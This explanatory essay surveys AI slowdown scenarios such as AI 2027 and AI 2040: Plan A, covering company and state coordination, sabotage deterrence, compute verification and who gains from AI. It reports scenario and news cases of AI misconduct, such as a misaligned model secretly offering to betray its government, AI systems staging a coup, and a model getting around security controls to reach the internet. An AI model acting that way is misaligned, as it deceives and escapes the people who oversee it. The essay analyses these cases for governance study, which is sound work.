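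The AI systems eventually bring about peace. DeepCent's model, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House. The two systems design a third one to enforce a treaty, and both countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. By 2030 the AI systems have organised a bloodless coup in China, elections have followed, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control.

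The Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and as many government officials, including the president, controls the American AI. Members can read the records of one another's conversations with the models, which makes it hard for any of them to plot in secret. They keep the 2028 election mostly fair. The scenario leaves open whether they later hand power to Congress and the public or keep it permanently, so even this hopeful ending could lead to a dictatorship by the committee.

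*AI 2027* describes its slowdown ending as "not a recommendation" and says that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It favors slowing down over racing but does not endorse many of the other choices in that ending. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that this ending was harder to write than the race ending because they were trying to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". That difficulty is a reason to act earlier, since OpenBrain's two-month lead runs out before the researchers are satisfied, and the company recovers only because the government gives it other companies' chips.

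Real leads are also small. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a variant of *AI 2027*, places two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain because several companies seemed to be competing for first place by early 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

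In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to slow down even if others raced, which counts against relying on a leader's restraint. Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* reports that the company dropped its binding commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outstripped its safety controls. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

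Yet Anthropic did slow down in November, when it had a small lead at best. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help develop more capable ones. No incident prompted the delay, which makes it the best evidence so far that a leading company will give up time voluntarily. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued and would recover part of the lost time.

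Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, though a broker also recommended the shares and the company joined a major index on the same day.

Anthropic hopes that good practices will spread as competitors copy them, which it calls a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that it could set an example from second place. The objection is fair, because a company that stays ahead so that it has time to be careful also makes everyone else believe they have less time.

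### Companies slow down together

If all the leading companies slow down, none has to fall behind the others. Executives who fear a catastrophe have reason to agree to this, and their employees can press them to do so. The agreement fails if one important company stays out, or if the companies can't tell whether the others are keeping to it.

Many people at competing AI companies accept this diagnosis. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter suggests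 that they don't expect to solve the problem without governments.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This was a change from 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland found from private conversations that most people at the leading companies didn't think they would need to slow down.

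Agreement in principle has produced little coordinated action. OpenAI paused some of its work twice, but it acted alone and after alarming incidents. In August, Axios reported that the company had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks following the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from pausing. These pauses show that a company will accept losses after a scare, which partly supports scenarios that rely on warning signs. They are weaker evidence that companies will slow down together before anything goes wrong.

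Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded its AI laboratory, had backed the direction of Amodei's September proposal. Google may have slowed work that outsiders can't see, so the releases don't prove bad faith. But its competitors have to decide whether to keep waiting without being able to see that work.

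On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise the limit in stages as they proved their safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that the proposal doesn't say what should happen to a company that breaks the limit. Without a common measure or a penalty, a company that puts the risk at 10% still has reason to race.

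Even a sincere agreement between companies to slow AI development might be illegal. Competitors who jointly restrict what they produce can look like a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

### One state regulates first

A national law can solve several of these problems. It applies to companies that would rather not take part, it can impose penalties, and a company that obeys it isn't joining a cartel. In the example, if B puts the risk at 10%, it would gain only 0.6 by racing while A slows, so a fine worth more than that would make B slow down too.

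Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law he wants. Frontier companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and outside evaluators would work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block training as well as releases. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. They also could not pass capability thresholds, set by an expert agency, without matching improvements in safety. Legislators would have to pass this law and a president enforce it. They might do so because voters are frightened, or because the companies want rules that bind their competitors.

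Regulation of this kind need not stop progress. IFP, an American think tank, points out that under a "paced" form of automated research, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, and the public could benefit more widely from existing AI.

The law's obvious weakness is that it applies only in the United States. If each waiting period delayed the next American model by its full length, and China didn't slow down, a six-month lead would last two or three generations of models. This is a worst case, since companies would use the wait for other work and could still do research with older models. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by keeping controls on chip exports and limiting China's remote access to data centres. Under his plan, the United States would therefore do what OpenBrain did in *AI 2027*, using its lead to allow time for safety work and making up the lost time with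 compute.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, quotes him as saying that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but he doesn't say how small they must be, so the worry is reasonable. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and mostly distrust the industry.

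Another critic, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. The same problem appears in *AI 2027*, where government oversight prevents a disaster and then leaves a small committee with enormous power. A scenario that relies on a regulator should specify who can overrule the regulator.

Events in 2026 have so far offered little support for the idea that the United States will regulate first. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company develops its next model. Ya Libnan reports that there were no new laws by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Stronger demands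 from the companies may eventually change that, but this is a poor record for a scenario that needs legislation within months.

### Rival states make an agreement

An agreement between the United States and China could remove the incentive that defeats national regulation. In Plan A, China is motivated by shared fears and a preference for a tie over a loss, and both governments could have these motives. Their interests also change as the race develops. In *AI 2027*, China wants a slowdown once it has fallen far behind in compute, but by then an American president can hope to win without one. An agreement may be easier to reach while neither country knows which will win.

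Each side also has to know that the other is complying. *AI 2027* describes four methods:

- Spies and satellites can look for large training runs, but a well-hidden project may escape them.
- Inspectors can check that chips are switched off. This is the most reliable method and a very expensive one.
- Tamper-resistant devices can report what chips are doing while they continue to run, if both countries help to design them and inspectors visit regularly.
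- AI might produce lie detectors good enough to question officials, though politicians have obvious reasons not to want them.

Secret data centres matter less under arrangements that keep monitored data centres running. If a country hides 5% of its former compute, it can do research at about 5% of its former speed. It would eventually get ahead if everyone else had switched off their chips, but it would struggle to catch up with countries still doing research in monitored data centres. This is an argument for supervised progress, as in Plan A, over the kind of full halt that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes.

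People disagree about how much new technology an agreement would need. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two countries could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This could work for known companies but wouldn't reveal a secret project, so governments would also need to know roughly where the chips are. But if there is little hidden compute, auditors could make a temporary slowdown possible long before engineers perfect the hardware, and the slowdown would give them time to do so.

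Diplomacy has begun, but it is far from the cooperation these scenarios assume. Axios reported that in September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The announcement supports the assumption that the two governments see some common danger, but not yet the assumption that either will accept limits, since a country can report incidents and continue to race.

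The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed it. Few governments would object to that principle, but a useful pact would have to define control and specify who checks for it and what happens to a country that loses it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also slow one another down without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching decisive superiority could secretly interfere with the rival's training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Knowing this, neither state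 would try to get too far ahead.

In the two-player example, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of winning. If p is 10% and sabotage leaves a racer with nothing, racing against a developer that slows down is worth 3.6 multiplied by the chance of escaping sabotage. A one-in-six chance of successful sabotage reduces that to 3, the same as slowing down. The threat can therefore help keep a slowdown in place, but it can't start one when both developers are already racing, because slowing down alone is still worth 0.

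Deterrence also requires each state to recognise when the other has gone too far. A breakthrough in AI research is harder to see than a missile launch, because it might consist of a few researchers changing some code. If the threshold is vague, a government may attack a harmless project or wait too long. Defenders of the idea can answer that a threat needn't be certain to discourage a gamble this large, and that governments can agree on clearer thresholds and allow inspections. That is a good answer, but agreeing on thresholds and inspections requires much of the cooperation that sabotage was supposed to replace.

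Sabotage may also just slow a rival down. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow the company by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February. At 40%, a year's work takes twenty months. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to favour cyberdefence over attack in the long run. Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but the victim may have nuclear weapons and might not treat the attack as limited.

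A country that expects sabotage has reason to bury its data centres, spread them out and keep their locations secret. Those precautions would make any later agreement harder to verify.

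## What the scenarios assume about deployment and who benefits

Even if rival developers keep their agreement, researchers use the extra time well, and the first superintelligent systems do what their operators intend, the result could still be disappointing. A company might keep its best systems to itself, a few shareholders might take almost all the new income, or people might hand over so many decisions that they lose most of their influence over their own society. A good outcome also requires that people put AI to use, that most of them gain from it, and that they keep a say in what happens next.

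Who benefits in a scenario depends much on what its writers assume about deployment. They choose how soon hospitals, companies and governments come to rely on a new system. They also choose who has access, which could be anyone who downloads the system, anyone who pays, or a few approved organisations. Another choice is whether AI systems work as tools, which help a person who makes the decisions, or as agents, which pursue a goal they are given by themselves, perhaps for weeks. These choices can matter as much as the technology. In two British government scenarios, for example, equally capable AI has very different results for workers.

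### The case for enormous benefits

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the best-known description of the benefits. It sketches the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, assuming that everything goes right. He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

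Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, as economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to production. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist. He rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

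He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vast increase in computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead.
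- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an aligned AI would not break laws or harm people to get around them.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Suppose researchers spend four years of a ten-year project thinking and planning, and six running experiments. An AI that does the thinking and planning a hundred times faster would shorten the project only to about six years. To finish in one year, it would also have to make the experiments faster, run more of them at once, or find a way to need fewer.

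Amodei thinks AI could do this in biology by acting as a virtual biologist that analyses data but also designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as gene editing. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

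From this he guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence. He thinks clinical trials are a smaller obstacle than they seem. They are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. The possible results he lists include preventing Alzheimer's disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

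Amodei's framework is more convincing than his estimates. Scientists who make several major discoveries may owe some of their success to better laboratories and funding, which extra intelligence wouldn't supply. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity only in hindsight, since biologists in the 1980s knew of thousands of other curiosities that led nowhere. The lifespan estimate extends a twentieth-century trend, but life expectancy rose then mainly because fewer children died. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing would need quite different treatments.

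He is less confident that the benefits will reach everyone. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, helped by treatments that are easy to distribute, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would probably need the whole decade. Corruption and weak institutions could prevent this growth altogether.

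His claims about governance are even weaker. He sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy or peace, and worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. In 2024 he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop AI quickly, restrict its adversaries' access to chips, and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Other governments would then have a reason to join, but the chip restrictions and the pursuit of military superiority would also encourage China to race.

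His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* turns to the risks of AI at the same level of ability, and repeats the 2024 definition word for word. In 2024 he already thought that market forces would deliver many of the benefits unless a disaster intervened, and that people could do more good by working on the risks, so his later call to pace frontier AI development is less of a reversal than it seems.

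### How quickly capability turns into benefit

Amodei's 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. That period has probably not started yet, since Anthropic says its September 2026 model is still far from replacing the company's researchers. But there is already evidence about how quickly less capable systems produce things people can use.

AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same developers, each release would have taken about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Developers still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone who wants it.

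The wider economy shows a similar gap. Ruan cites a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which workers adopted chatbots rapidly but their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first years. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) call the economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing disappointing so far. They attribute this to slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganise their work. Productivity often falls and later rises after a new technology arrives, because firms pay for changes before those changes bring results.

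These results support Amodei's framework because they show that other factors limit what extra intelligence can achieve. They are evidence against any scenario in which benefits follow within months of a technical breakthrough. The benefits could still grow, because today's tools need people at most stages and future systems may not. A delay would also give workers and governments time to adapt.

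The same evidence gives companies a reason to remove people from the process. If AI writes code much faster than employees can review it, a manager who wants more releases will be tempted to let AI review it.

### Tools or agents

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) describes two scenarios in which people resist this temptation or spread power widely enough to limit the damage. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing researchers and technologists. The institute does not present either scenario as its preferred future. It worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each.

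In the Tool AI scenario, developers build advanced systems that people can control. Many of these systems are narrow, and developers avoid making any of them too general or independent. Scientists and officials use them to work faster but still rely on their own judgement. The hope is that people could get many of the benefits they expect from AGI without building it. AlphaFold, which only predicts the structures of proteins, is an existing example of a narrow system, and it earned its creators a Nobel Prize.

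The other scenario explores "d/acc", which stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and cooperate without a central authority, including systems that preserve privacy. The d/acc scenario is mainly about who controls technology and which kinds develop fastest, whereas the Tool AI scenario limits what AI does on its own.

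The two approaches could support each other. For instance, a hospital might run a narrow system on its own computers. Erkers discusses combining the approaches in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). But the two can also conflict, because keeping every system a tool requires control over what people do with it, and that control is hard to maintain when power is decentralised. The writer of a d/acc scenario also has to explain why defences would improve faster than attacks once anyone can download powerful models.

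Competition is the main problem for Tool AI. Someone using a tool has to read its advice, decide what to do and then do it, whereas an agent can carry out the whole task. As AI gets faster, the person becomes the slowest part of the process, so companies that remove that person gain an advantage over those that don't. An investor writing in Fortune (2026) argues that tools needing supervision can't compete with products that finish months of work in a weekend. The investor's firm has led large funding rounds for autonomous systems, so the argument partly promotes its own business, but those rounds also show that some investment is going to such systems.

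Defenders of tools can reply that competition takes place within rules. A drug company could sell its products sooner if it skipped clinical trials, but the law doesn't let it. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* combines its case for tools with a ban on uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence. Its definition of a tool also covers more than systems like AlphaFold. A tool could be general and powerful, perhaps because it combines many limited components, as long as it was strictly controllable. Keep The Future Human says that people would have to be closely involved and make the important decisions themselves, and that any action the system took alone would have to stay within guaranteed limits.

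This answers the claim that competition makes agents inevitable, but only if governments can enforce the rule. They would have to define an agent in a way that companies couldn't easily evade, since a tool becomes something like an agent when its user approves every suggestion without reading it. They would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, so a Tool AI scenario depends on the same kind of cooperation as a slowdown. The Centre for Future Generations' "A bright winter" avoids this difficulty by assuming that agents continue to struggle with complex tasks, so people settle for tools.

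Staying with tools could also delay medical progress. Keep The Future Human promises "all of the benefits without the risks", but Amodei expects rapid progress in biology because AI would direct research rather than only assist with it. If he is right, a world limited to tools would find many of the same cures later, and some people would die before then. The Foresight Institute's more modest claim, that tools could provide many of the benefits, is easier to defend. RAND has modelled the economic effects of the two extremes, a "Tool World" in which AI only assists people and an "Agent World" in which AI systems work at least as well as humans and can replicate themselves. Much of the practical disagreement is about which systems to allow between these extremes.

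### Who gets the income

Faster growth doesn't guarantee that workers earn more. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it as wages. If AI doubles output to 200 but labour's share falls to 20%, total wages fall from 60 to 40.

| | Before AI | After AI | After a transfer of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 160 | 140 |

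Wages fall from 60 to 40 even though the economy has doubled. A transfer of 20, which is 10% of output, restores workers' income. The government could raise it by taxing the owners' income at 12.5%, and the owners would still have three and a half times their original income.

Growth makes the transfer easier to afford. Suppose workers originally receive 60% of an output of 100. If labour's share fell to zero, restoring their original income of 60 would take 30% of an output of 200, but only 6% of an output of 1,000. Restoring their original 60% share would take a larger transfer. Even if labour's share fell only to 20%, workers would need a transfer of 80 from an output of 200, or 40% of output. "Everyone benefits" could mean that workers keep their original income or their original share, so a scenario's author should say which.

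The calculation takes the fall in labour's share as given. Growiec and colleagues explain why it might happen, using a simple model:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Output depends on physical capital, such as buildings, machines, chips and robots, and on instructions for using it, which can come from human mental work or AI software. Most of the income goes to whatever is scarce and essential. While some tasks still need people, human work remains scarce and wages hold up. Once AI can do every essential task, companies can copy the software onto any available hardware, so instructions become plentiful. Chips and robots take longer to build, so their owners eventually receive almost all the income.

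| Scenario | Who receives the income in the long run | Inequality among people |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Workers and owners of physical capital | Rises, then falls back towards its earlier level |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks | Workers and owners of physical capital | May stay high for longer, then falls back |
| AI automates all essential tasks | Owners of physical capital | Rises until it reflects who owns capital |
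| AI systems control their own earnings | Increasingly the AI systems | May fall, within a shrinking human economy |
| AI takes over | AI systems | AI systems decide what people get, possibly nothing |

Full automation would make incomes much more unequal because people own very different amounts of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

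Growiec and colleagues conclude that after full automation, only policies aimed at the ownership of physical capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality effectively. One is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by a capital tax and rising with capital income. Another is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to a share of capital income. People could not sell this right, because sales would concentrate ownership again. Plan A's citizen's dividend, funded by selling permits to build chips and robots, works much like a basic income funded by a capital tax.

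Taxing the use of AI might help for a while, but the model predicts that in the long run software earns too small a share of income for the tax to matter. That prediction is open to doubt because the model doesn't specify how much monopoly power companies have, and if only a few had the best systems, they might charge high prices for a long time. The model also doesn't forecast when any of this would happen, and its policy analysis assumes that people have avoided an AI takeover.

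Redistribution is harder across borders. Owners can move capital to countries with lower taxes, and a country that imports its AI sends much of the income it generates abroad. In the model, measured inequality within that country may fall because the richest owners live elsewhere, but its government has less to redistribute. A scenario could therefore solve redistribution within the United States and still leave most of the world's population worse off.

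Universal basic capital may be easier to sustain than a tax-funded basic income. Growiec and colleagues speculate that owners would keep looking for ways to avoid the tax and would lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. In the worked example, workers get their 20 back only as long as they can make the government pay it. But wages also come with bargaining power, as Ruan points out, along with status, skills and social connections. Amodei is not very worried about people losing meaning, since most people enjoy things that others do far better. He is less sure how people would support themselves once AI is cheaper than human labour at almost everything, and thinks a basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

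### How people might lose their say

People could lose influence even if no AI seizes power. A company lets AI set its prices because it does this better than the managers did, and its competitors do the same to survive. A ministry uses AI to draft regulations that no official has time to study. Voters ask AI systems which policies would help them. Governments that once depended on taxes from workers come to depend on a few companies. Each step is sensible for whoever takes it. But after twenty years, nobody may understand these systems well enough to take the decisions back, and anyone who tried would lose to competitors who didn't.

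Growiec and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and co-authors, when they describe companies that voluntarily let AI manage its own earnings to increase profits or market share. In their scenario, the AI systems respect human property and invest what they earn. The human economy survives but becomes a shrinking share of the total. This would not be a viatopia, even if everyone were comfortable, because people would have little power to change direction.

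One hopeful reply is that AI could also make it much easier for people to cooperate. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much effort to find out the facts, work out what each person wants, negotiate, and check that people keep their promises. Economists call these efforts transaction costs. A trustworthy AI advocate could do much of this work for each person, negotiating with millions of other advocates at once. Secure hardware and reliable sensors could then show whether everyone was keeping to the agreement.

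Groups that cooperated in this way could fund things that markets tend to neglect, such as early detection of epidemics and more secure software. Better defences would make them harder to attack, and greater prosperity would make others want to join. Honesty and respect for others' rights would then help groups compete, rather than being eroded by competition. Even an AI more powerful than any individual might prefer to trade with such a coalition than to fight it, particularly if there were plenty of unclaimed resources in the universe.

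Giving people AI advocates is a real answer to the claim that competition must destroy whatever people value. But it assumes that AI progress is gradual, that no single actor can overpower everyone else, that the advocates are aligned, and that defending is easier than attacking. It also doesn't ensure a fair result, because people who start with more usually gain more from trade. If Alice has two units of wealth, Bob has one, and both double every year, Bob will always have half as much as Alice. But he will reach her current level in a year, so the inequality may not seem so bad.

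That is reassuring about medicine or housing, which Bob can enjoy however much Alice has, but less so about land or political influence, where Alice can outbid him every year. Someone who owns nothing and can no longer sell their work does not share in the doubling. Even an excellent AI advocate would have little to bargain with for that person except a vote and whatever rights the law still protected. Those rights, and perhaps a share of the capital, are easier to secure while employers still need workers.

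## A full example: the scenario AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A combines assumptions about alignment, cooperation and shared benefits in one story. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on it. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names six writers: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

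"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes wise choices only by the United States. All other actors follow their incentives and cheat when they would benefit from it. The scenario also relies on estimates of facts that no president can control, such as how hard alignment is and how easily a country could hide a data centre.

| Period | Events | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a transparency law, and AI dominates the presidential election | American choices |
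| 2029 | The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly | An American choice and China's interests |
| 2030 | Monitoring is ready | One or two years of engineering |
| 2030–35 | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability | Each country's confidence that the other complies |
| 2035–40 | AI stays at about the level of top human experts | Containment, and AI systems that do useful research |
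| About 2040 | AI systems take over some state powers, and superintelligence follows | A solution to alignment |

### From crisis to agreement

The AI Futures Project begins the story in 2027, when AI agents are a normal part of the workforce and the power of a few AI companies has become a political crisis. A new law makes the companies report how they intend their models to behave. It also limits how far ahead their internal systems can be of the ones they release. During the 2028 campaign, both presidential candidates propose increasingly dramatic measures. After several frightening episodes, officials conclude that they have no control over the AI race, but analysts warn that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it.

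The president therefore proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. This happens about a year before AI can take over programming. The team thinks an earlier start would be safer, because any secret project would then begin with weaker AI.

The agreement has to work even if each government tries as hard as it can to cheat, so it focuses on chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records help inspectors trace the rest. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed sites where each country can monitor what the other is doing.

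Other countries join with little formal power, and in return they get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Each government, rather than a world regulator, regulates its own companies, and the other governments can check the results.

In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo compared this to US-Soviet cooperation during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would stay in constant contact rather than sign a treaty and go home. The wartime allies didn't trust each other either, and Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project. The comparison helps show how rivals could cooperate, but it is less helpful on why they would, because the allies were fighting an enemy everyone could see, while many officials doubt that a misaligned superintelligence will ever exist.

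Kokotajlo also thinks a leading country has more reason to restrain itself with AI than it had with nuclear weapons. Superintelligence could turn on its owners, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do, and it could help a president become a dictator at home, which is hard to do with nuclear weapons.

He has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely so much on American progress that slowing America would slow China too. One possible first step is to require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. This wouldn't need Chinese consent, but Americans would have to accept a handicap before China had promised anything.

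### How much a country could hide

About 99% of the world's AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total. After that, monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

A country could hide more or less than the remaining 1%, because inspectors could trace some of it and a government could divert chips before they reached a large data centre. The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. This assumes that the United States also does its job well but finds no unambiguous evidence. The team sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside this range.

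In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, says that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. That is close to the top of the team's range, so it makes more sense as a cautious round number than as a best guess. He also applies the 1.5% to China's own chips, whereas the team's range is a share of the world's. If China had a tenth of the world's AI compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

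| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 99% | Share of the world's AI compute in large data centres that are easy to declare |
| 98.5% | Share of existing chips that inspectors could find, in Alexander's summary |
| 0.1–1.4% | Share of the world's AI compute that China could secretly divert |
| 0.25% | Share that the covert project has in the branch of the story where China cheats |

The last figure comes from a team member's reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement. In that branch, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of those 200 million were used for AI research, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the world's AI research compute at that time.

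The reader asked why the project needs more than ten years to do work that the leading companies would have finished in about one year. If research speed were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years. In the scenario, it reaches superintelligence in about 2044, presumably partly because it can use what everyone else publishes.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project would stay hidden and also win at less than 10%, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One critic replied that China would benefit anyway because the deal would slow America down, but China gets that benefit by signing, whether it cheats or not. Cheating adds a small chance of winning and a risk of restarting a race that China was losing. It might still appeal to Chinese leaders who suspect that Washington has a secret project.

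### Four principles

Kokotajlo summarised the plan as four principles. The first is to *buy time*, which means that governments prevent an intelligence explosion but let AI improve at a more ordinary pace.

Under total research transparency, companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, but keep customers' conversations and the trained models private. Outside researchers can then improve on each other's safety work and notice dangerous practices. They can also see which values a company is giving to AI systems that may soon run much of the economy. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the testing organisation METR, adds that transparency would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies depend on.

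*Broad diffusion* means that the public has access to AI nearly as good as the best, and other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate everyone else's jobs before their own, but they are doing the opposite. He expects diffusion to follow from the extra time and the transparency, because nobody can get far ahead while publishing everything.

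*Reversibility* deals with a danger that the other principles create. The world keeps building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. Governments therefore agree in advance that if the deal collapses, they will destroy the data centres built since it was made. They put these data centres within the other side's reach, with American ones in places like Mongolia and Chinese ones apparently in Canada. This "mutually assured compute destruction" resembles the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, except that both countries accept it as part of a deal.

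According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan's central claim is that a compute treaty is needed in place of voluntary promises by AI companies.

### A slowdown with very fast growth

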